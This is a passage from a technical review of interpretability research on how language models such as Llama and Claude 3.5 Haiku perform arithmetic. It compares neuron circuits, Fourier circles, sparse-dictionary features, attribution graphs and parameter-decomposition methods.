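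Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day shifts a weekday's position on the circle slightly towards its neighbour. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Descriptions unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday along the circle had almost no effect when the model had to predict an hour. These results would be surprising if Llama calculated dates by rotating smoothly around the week. If it only has to convert each day to a number, seven separate states are enough.

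### Steering the sum

To see how the model represents the sum at layer 18, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to predict $\cos(2\pi s/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/T)$ for the sum $s$. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. They also worked for longer periods, though with less distinct peaks, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 from these. Although trained only on plain sums, the same probes produced circles with the same periods for hours, months and weekdays.

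They then used the probe directions to change the model's answers. For a target sum of 6, they set the angle on each circle to the position of 6, which should make the model answer June whatever the original question. On average, the probability shifted to the intended month.

However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, steering "Three months after January" largely failed, while steering "Seven months after January" worked for most targets. For this reason, the researchers call their account "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company Goodfire's summary of the study.

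The need for such a large change weakens the evidence that the circles alone carry the sum. Patching the full subspaces works with natural values, but those subspaces can hold information besides the circles. The model may also hold the old sum in other directions, which the enlarged circles would have to outweigh. The researchers changed the output of layer 18, after the neurons had fired, so steering tests how later layers use the angles, but not whether the neurons read angles.

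Weekdays caused another difficulty because the model doesn't seem to count Monday as 1. Patching from weekdays into addition gave results four too large, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand the model's numbering.

The two numberings agree for sums from 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, then 12 is also a Monday, because it is seven days later. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 12 from 2. This may explain why both numberings worked, but not how the model picks the right day for other sums.

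### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write to the answer subspace. For each neuron, they calculated the share of its writing vector's length that lies in the subspace:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

A random vector would score about 0.06 for addition, because the subspace has 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. The cut-off is well above chance, but a neuron that barely passes has 84% of its vector's squared length outside the subspace, so it may have other effects.

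The same cut-off selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one were among the 28 addition neurons. The researchers then tested how much the model depends on this group by setting neurons in layer 18 to zero. The table gives accuracy for plain addition and for calendar and clock questions with offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 deleted |
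|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |

Deleting the 28 neurons did far more damage than deleting the more than 14,000 others in the layer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the 28 activations, addition accuracy fell to 3%. These neurons also mattered for questions with different wording. On one rephrased weekday question, accuracy was 98% with only these neurons kept in layer 18 and 50% without them.

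These figures don't mean that 28 neurons are enough to add, because every other layer stayed intact. Without the 28, the model still answered 24% of additions correctly, compared with 0.5% by chance. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. The cut-off may also have missed some neurons in layer 18. When only the 28 were kept in that layer, most of the new errors involved two large operands, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with long periods.

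The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 group, for instance, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Each group writes to the circle whose period matches its neurons' firing. Sorting the neurons only by the similarity of their writing vectors recovers the same groups, without using the Fourier probes.

### How the neurons add 18 and 4

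The neurons can add angles by multiplying their two readings, called the gate and "up" readings. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. Feucht and colleagues call these split neurons.

In neuron 8,887, for example, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up reading responds when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The neuron should therefore respond strongly to 15 + 6 but not to 17 + 4, although both make 21, so it doesn't follow a rule about the result. The model needs other neurons with period 5 to detect the same remainder when it comes from other pairs of inputs.

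An idealised circuit shows how split neurons could add angles exactly. Llama passes the gate reading through the SiLU function, $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, which behaves like a smoothed ReLU. Take one neuron with gate reading $g$ and up reading $u$, and a second with both signs reversed. Their activations add up to the product:

$$\text{SiLU}(g)\,u + \text{SiLU}(-g)(-u) = gu.$$

If $g$ is $\cos wa$ and $u$ is $\cos wb$, where $w = 2\pi/T$, the pair computes $\cos wa\cos wb$. This is one of the four products in the angle-addition identities, so eight neurons would be enough for one circle. Llama's period-5 group, however, has six neurons, and their combined output points only roughly in the right direction.

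In plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed, meaning both readings respond to both operands. Mixed neurons can still multiply the operands' features, since expanding $(p+q)(r+s)$ gives products of terms from each bracket. Only some neurons, and only on calendar and clock questions, have a separate reading for each operand.

Feucht and colleagues drew the neurons' outputs for "four hours after 18:00" as arrows on each circle, like those in the earlier ten-neuron example. The table gives the angles that exact addition would produce.

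| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

On all four circles, the arrows added up to a direction that matched 22. But 2, 42 and 62 have the same directions on these circles, and they would give the answers 02:00, 18:00 and 14:00. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt. Something else must rule out these alternatives, such as neurons that the cut-off missed or information from other layers.

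In principle, the period-20 circle contains all the information in the three shorter ones, but shorter periods separate neighbouring sums more clearly, as the earlier comparison of periods showed.

Two neurons handle period 2. Neuron 10,297 fires when one number is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Neuron 1,712 fires only when both numbers are even. Their writing vectors point in almost the same direction within the answer subspace, but neuron 1,712 always has a negative activation, so the two push the sum in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues deleted just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

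A researcher who described this pair only as a parity circle would miss that neuron 1,712's rule concerns the operands. The neuron doesn't fire for two odd numbers, even though their sum is also even.

### Rules and angles in the same layer

Many of these neurons look like the modulo heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. A neuron that repeats every five sums would naturally match a rule about remainders after division by 5. Each match would be a separate rule in the catalogue, but the writing vectors show that the neurons in a group jointly produce one angle. Six circles therefore describe the output of these 28 neurons more simply than 28 rules do.

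The neurons are still a useful unit. Only a few matter, deleting them has a large effect, and each has a period and a recognisable response to the operands. Within the selected set, the neurons' writing weights are enough to recover the groups. The circles in this layer can be found in the neuron basis, although someone who labelled each neuron separately would probably miss them.

Feucht and colleagues didn't test whether the angles fully explain the neurons. Such a test could replace the 28 activations with values calculated from the angles, or rotate the input to one group. The swaps before the layer 18 MLP come close to a rotation, but they replace a whole month or hour and don't isolate one circle.

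It is also unclear how far the account extends to other heuristic neurons. Feucht and colleagues studied one layer of one model, while Nikankin and colleagues described neurons from layer 16 to the output. Many of those neurons respond to ranges, for which the evidence of shared circles is weakest. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Those layers might continue an orderly procedure or use separate rules.

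### Grouping neurons by digit

Neurons can also be grouped by the digit they help produce. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit answer as one token.

The researchers used additions and subtractions of three-digit numbers without carries or borrows. They measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished the possible calculations at one digit position. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, for example, may belong to the units group, because both sums include 7 + 1 in the units. They then swapped one group's activations between prompts. Moving the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

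Llama3-8B's top answer changed to exactly the intended mixture in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The figures for Llama3-70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The researchers tried several cut-offs for each group and reported the one that worked best. When the swaps changed the answer, they mostly changed only the intended digit.

In Llama3-8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of these groups, while Feucht and colleagues needed only 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. The results can still be compatible, because Baeumel and colleagues selected every neuron whose activation varied enough with a digit, whether or not it affected the answer. A large group could work because it includes the few neurons that affect the answer.

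The choice of token also affects these groups. Gemma 2 9B writes answers one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds in this task. Just before it writes the first digit, it has a large hundreds group and no units group.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron for remainders after division by 5 could help with the units digit, and one for results from 900 to 999 could help with the hundreds digit. They inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each of ten layers and found that the neurons' rules usually matched the digit. The check was small and informal, and they describe the results as preliminary.

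*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) instead divides the computation by layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, linear probes first decoded the form of the expression. They decoded sums and carries almost perfectly by layer 19, but could reliably decode all the individual digits of the answer only after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

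This order doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes a whole number before it separates the digits, because each of Yan's probes for sums only needed to distinguish results within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The probes also don't show whether the model calculates carries, since they might predict them from the operands' digits.

The digit account and the circles overlap on the units digit, which the circle of period 10 represents, but they differ on the tens. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Levy and Geva could often change a number as intended by moving one digit five places around its own circle. Going from 39 to 40 is a jump of 36° on a circle for the tens digit, but a step of 3.6° on a circle of period 100, the same as going from 38 to 39.

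A test with carries could help distinguish these accounts. Baeumel and colleagues took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 and moved it into 347 + 231 = 578. The source sum ends in 2 and carries a 1 into the tens. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572, which keep the old tens digit, gained more probability than answers like 582, which add the carry. The researchers concluded that the model handles carries separately from the digit groups.

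The separate-digit account predicts 572 here. If the long-period circles still indicate a number close to 578 while the short-period ones indicate a last digit of 2, the better match is 582, which is 4 away from 578, while 572 is 6 away. Other pairs don't distinguish the accounts. For example, both predict 576 when the units group from 347 + 419 = 766 is put into 347 + 230 = 577. The published averages mix the two kinds of pair, but sorting the trials by which candidate is closer would make it possible to compare the accounts.

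## Re-describing the mechanism in sparse-dictionary features

Feucht and colleagues had to decide which quantities to look for before searching. With a sparse dictionary, researchers train the features first and then work out what each one responds to. Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. If the heuristic rules appear only because researchers chose neurons as the unit, dictionary features should reveal something else.

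### How a dictionary is trained

The encoder formula given earlier turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$. A sparse autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes total activation. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Neither term rewards features for being interpretable or for matching the steps of the model's computation.

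Transcoders are trained in much the same way, but because they predict an MLP's output, their features can stand in for its neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features at layer $k$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l$ is

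$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^k.$$

The sparsity penalty for each feature is $\lambda\tanh(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\,a_i)$, where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $w_i$ contains all its output weights, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the factor $\lVert w_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the output vectors to compensate.

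The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token, and leaves a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, a dictionary of 10 million features leaves an error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's MLPs with this dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident, but the two models still disagreed often.

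### Tracing a circuit through the features

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at every layer and token position. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

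Fixing these quantities makes the connections between features linear. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to the input of a later feature $t$. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly $t$ reads what $s$ writes, either directly from the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. If $s$ has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of $t$. The researchers draw the features as nodes and these contributions as edges, which gives an attribution graph. The errors appear as nodes without inputs, because nothing in the dictionary explains where they come from.

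A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the modified model, so it was tested by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Disturbances had similar effects in the two models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

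*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Haiku, reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. One reason for the failures is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added this information to the graphs.

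### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible prompts, so the researchers could run all of them and plot each feature's activation for every pair of operands, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Each plot therefore shows every case in this task where the feature fires.

The attribution graph for "36+59=" has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding 6 and 9 as last digits, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5.

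The estimate of 92 and the last digit 5 are enough to find the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. In this idealised version, the model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, as long as its estimate is off by less than 5. A worse estimate would give 85 or 105, the same kind of error that GPT-J made most often.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path look-up-table features, because they respond to a particular combination of inputs, as an entry in an addition table does. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. Before any layer has combined the operands, the input to a feature is a sum $p(a) + q(b)$, and any such sum satisfies

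$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left exceed its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then exceed it too, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But the model can use separate features for pairs such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and a later feature can combine them. In the graphs, features for answers ending in 5 do receive input from look-up features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

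A neuron in a plain MLP has the same limitation, but a gated neuron does not. Suppose its gate reading is positive for 1 and negative for 2, and its other reading is positive for 4 and negative for 3. The product is then positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A standard transcoder trained on a gated model such as Llama could still need look-up features here, because its features only add their inputs. In that case the extra step would come from the dictionary, not the model.

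To test the two paths in Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a last digit of 9 made it answer 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The paths are therefore largely separate, but the labels don't reliably predict which digit an intervention will produce.

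When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation is not evidence that it uses column addition.

### The same features in tables and citations

The look-up feature for 6 + 9 also fires in texts that don't contain an explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where a period began at minute 6 and similar periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It also fired in a table of costs that rose by about 9,000 per row, just before the model had to predict 35,820 after 26,880.

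The most detailed example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit of a sum even when the prompt only implies the addition.

These examples make the features look more consistent than heuristic neurons, whose labels often changed when Naganna and colleagues moved the same calculation into code or a word problem. But the comparison is uneven because Naganna and colleagues counted the labels of every neuron in their shared set, while Lindsey and colleagues selected a few examples in which the feature's role was clear.

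A feature's output can also serve as an intermediate result. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Together with features that respond to multi-step expressions, they also activate later features that lead to the correct answer, 27. A rule that could only promote a final answer would hinder the model here, because it would only push towards 9.

### Rules of thumb in another unit

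Haiku's features mostly follow the same kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons. Some respond to the range or last digit of the operands, and others to the range or last digit of the result. Hardly any represent the full answer before the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the models they studied use several intermediate heuristics rather than a single coherent procedure.

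Finding similar rules in a different model and with a different unit makes it harder to attribute them to the neuron basis alone. However, neurons and dictionary features both apply a nonlinearity to a weighted sum or product of readings, and the features are trained to be active on few inputs. The researchers also labelled both using the same kind of plot. A shared bias toward units that respond to limited regions could make both methods show ranges and last digits, even if the model represents the numbers continuously.

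The main advance is that the attribution graph shows which rules feed into which others, whereas Nikankin and colleagues treated the rules largely as a collection. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a change from a "bag of heuristics" to a "graph of heuristics". The graph can be used to predict intermediate quantities, and interventions partly confirmed these predictions, which we wouldn't expect from an unordered collection of rules.

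Ameisen and colleagues also think the features are compatible with the Clock algorithm. The last-digit path resembles a calculation on short periods, and the size path resembles one on long periods. But some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95_ or 9_, and Fourier features don't describe these responses well. They warn that some weaker, roughly periodic features may be artefacts of periodic number representations, and that the dictionary may not divide the computation in the simplest way.

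Dictionary features don't remove the labelling problem either. The researchers first thought, based on examples in ordinary text, that the 6 + 9 feature responded to any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could check every two-digit addition. Most tasks have no such complete set of inputs.

### How many neurons a task needs

A common argument for dictionaries is that a circuit made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts per template to find the important units and 40 other pairs to test them. They estimated each unit's effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the units with the largest effects and set the rest to their average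 values.

Circuits built from the MLP's hidden activations $z$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output $m$, the usual baseline. This is probably because one neuron's writing vector affects many coordinates of $m$, so a circuit needs many of them to preserve what a single neuron does.

Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect. They replaced the usual method, integrated gradients, with RelP. Integrated gradients moves an activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the output's gradient over those steps. RelP needs only one backward pass through a simplified model, in which each nonlinearity multiplies its input by a number that is fixed for a given prompt. For example, SiLU is $x$ times a factor that depends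 on $x$, and RelP holds that factor constant.

RelP also corrects for the multiplication in gated MLPs. For a product $gu$, multiplying each factor by its slope credits both $g$ and $u$ with $gu$, or $2gu$ in total. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the actual product. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and measured the resulting circuits in the original model.

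With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Arora and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders and let each autoencoder's circuit include that autoencoder's error.

Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they tested neurons differently from Arora and colleagues. They set every neuron below a chosen activation level to zero, although a neuron's activation level may not reflect how much it matters for a particular answer. They also measured performance on general text, while Arora and colleagues chose neurons for one task. The results are therefore compatible, and neither paper compares a cross-layer transcoder with the best neuron circuit on the same task.

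A small circuit shows that few units are needed, but not that those units have clear meanings. The agreement task measures only a preference between two verb forms, and a neuron can help produce that preference while responding to many unrelated things in other texts.

Another of their experiments shows the difference. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, traced 257 neurons, and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups of features Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states.

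The automatic description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is about words ending in "un". The group names describe what these neurons do on this prompt better than what they respond to in general. The other 234 neurons are also part of the traced circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

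For arithmetic, these results weaken one reason for rejecting neurons as the unit of analysis. They don't settle whether many heuristic neurons are fragments of one variable, because a variable split among 200 neurons could also produce a small and faithful circuit.

### How a dictionary cuts a curve into pieces

Dictionary features can be fragments too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, a space and "tin" will fit but a space and "aluminum" won't. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line has, although it receives only tokens, without their lengths.

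Ten features respond to the number of characters since the last line break, each over a different range. Some ranges overlap, so at one point in the example text, a feature for about 35–55 characters and another for about 45–65 are both active. The ranges widen as the count increases. Individually, the features look like ten rules, each testing whether the count falls within a range.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The ten features are spread along this curve. Usually two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths give a position between them, so the ten features can reconstruct 150 counts quite accurately.

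The model uses this curve. Deleting the curve's six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the current count's position on the curve with another count's, this changed whether the model started a new line.

A calculation shows why sparse training tends to produce such pieces. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has $m$ features whose unit-length directions are evenly spaced around it. Any point on the circle is exactly a nonnegative combination of its two nearest features. If the point lies halfway between them, the activations of those two features add up to $1/\cos(180°/m)$.

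| Features on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Total activation halfway between them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 2.00 |
| 5 | 72° | 1.24 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.05 |
| 20 | 18° | 1.01 |

Three features are enough to reconstruct the whole circle, but a penalty on total activation favours more. The benefit of each additional feature shrinks quickly, and a dictionary with limited room may do better to use those features for something else. The number of features therefore depends on the dictionary's size and training, even though the circle stays the same.

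The strongest reason to treat the character count as one variable is how Haiku compares it with the line width. Certain attention heads apply a linear transformation that shifts the whole count curve relative to a similar curve for line width. Before the transformation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so these heads respond when the end of the line is near.

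One such head isn't enough, because it would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads apply different shifts, and their combined output separates all the relevant distances.

Here the model's own weights shift the whole curve at once, whereas in the ten-neuron example a researcher had to rotate the input to find out whether the neurons shared a variable. The same computation can be written as a list of connections between count features and width features, and Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as valid apart from the reconstruction error. The list is longer, and they call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

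The features were still needed to find the curve. The researchers first tried probes and patching alone, but didn't know which quantities to look for. A linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could easily have led them to think that the model stores it along a straight line.

Haiku's features for the approximate size of a sum might also be pieces of a curve. That would make "the sum is near 92" a position on a scale rather than a separate rule. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this for addition. The look-up features would be harder to explain this way because they depend on a combination of two numbers.

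### Why the features are not unique

A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, but two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features. One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

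The character-count features are more stable. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges, so the larger dictionaries didn't cut the curve into smaller pieces. They suggest that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor. But they did see some splitting. Three features respond to roughly the same character counts, but one is active for lines of any width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

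Researchers can compensate for splitting by grouping related features, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their analysis of 36 + 59. Grouping takes a lot of work and can lose information, and the diagram depends partly on which groups the researchers choose. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they at least could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

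A related problem is feature absorption. Suppose one direction $u$ represents American cities and a perpendicular direction $v$ represents New York, so that a text about New York produces $u + v$. A dictionary could reconstruct this activation with one feature for each direction, or with a single New York feature that writes $u + v$ while the city feature stays inactive. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because only one feature is active. The city feature then appears to represent American cities except New York, although the model's own city direction has no such exception.

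The same could happen in arithmetic. A feature for sums ending in 5 might not activate on 95 because a more specific feature already covers that sum. A researcher might then mistake a gap created by the dictionary for a gap in the model's rule. Some newer dictionaries learn general and specific features together, which Ameisen and colleagues think may help with both splitting and absorption.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries eventually reach a complete set of basic features. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionaries had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, which broke many features down further. For example, a feature for Einstein became a combination of features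 for scientists, Germany and famous people. The larger dictionaries had therefore not found indivisible units. Leask and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful and suggest choosing a size that suits the task.

The type of dictionary can change the number of steps in a circuit. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it can omit steps the original model takes.

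A more basic objection is that a dictionary can produce interpretable features even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained models. This is possible because a random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond to a recognisable set of words without reflecting any learned computation.

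A clear label is therefore weak evidence about how a model works. Interventions such as the swap in the journal citation are stronger evidence, because a random network doesn't produce a correct answer that a feature could change.

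## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a different function that gives similar outputs, so some steps in circuits built from it may belong to the transcoder rather than the model. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own weights into parts and leaving its nonlinearities unchanged.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, which makes the weights a natural place to look for them. They accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but consider it too long and its parts polysemantic. A mechanism can use many neurons in several layers, and each of those neurons can serve other mechanisms. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in this way, the weights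 that store it still form one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Deleting that direction should remove the fact and leave unrelated answers unchanged.

If many heuristic neurons each represent part of one variable, a method that decomposes the weights might find that variable without anyone choosing neurons, features or circles as the unit of analysis in advance.

### Three requirements for a component

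Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and learns components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length. Training pushes them towards three properties.

The components should add up to the original weights, so training minimises the squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$. The paper calls this property faithfulness, although the faithfulness scores in earlier sections concern behaviour rather than weights.

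Each input should need few components. For an input $x$, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the $k$ most influential ones to get a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and training minimises

$$D\big(f_\theta(x),\ f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),$$

the difference between the outputs of the original and the reduced network.

Each component should also be simple. The penalty for complexity is $\sum |\lambda|^p$, where the $\lambda$ are the singular values of the active components' matrices and $p$ is between 0 and 1. It roughly counts how many independent directions a component reads from and writes to. The simplest possible matrix has rank one, so it reads from one direction and writes to one.

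Dropping any of these requirements would allow a useless decomposition. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. Without the limit on active components, each weight could be its own component. If the components didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could form a new network that merely imitates the old one.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a small network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The network has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of its 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at a time. It spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions, so labelling the neurons one by one would give a confusing list.

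APD recovered one component for each function, and each component used much the same neurons as its function did in the original network. When the researchers deleted half of the components, the output changed only slightly if they kept those for the active inputs, but a lot if they deleted them. Some components also handled part of a second function. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, although components could still span both layers.

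### Rank-one parts and random deletions

APD is expensive because every component is as large as the whole network, and its results depend heavily on $k$, which the researcher has to guess. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, remove both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts,

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top,$$

where part $c$ reads the direction $V_c$ and writes the direction $U_c$. A neuron's reading weights already form a part of this kind, and so do its writing weights. The neuron basis is therefore one of the decompositions the method could return, if it met the requirements best.

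In place of $k$, SPD trains a small network for each part to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays intact. A part with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully deleted and fully present, and the output should stay the same in every case. Training rewards matching outputs, parts that add up to the original weights, and low importance values.

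The deletions are random because deleting all the supposedly unimportant parts together can hide what they do. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant. Random deletions will eventually remove only one of them, which changes the logit by 3.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. SPD recovered the five feature directions almost exactly, and their lengths were within 1% of the true ones on average. The lengths APD found were about 11% too short. A standard singular value decomposition couldn't recover the five directions, because it finds at most two parts in a matrix of rank two.

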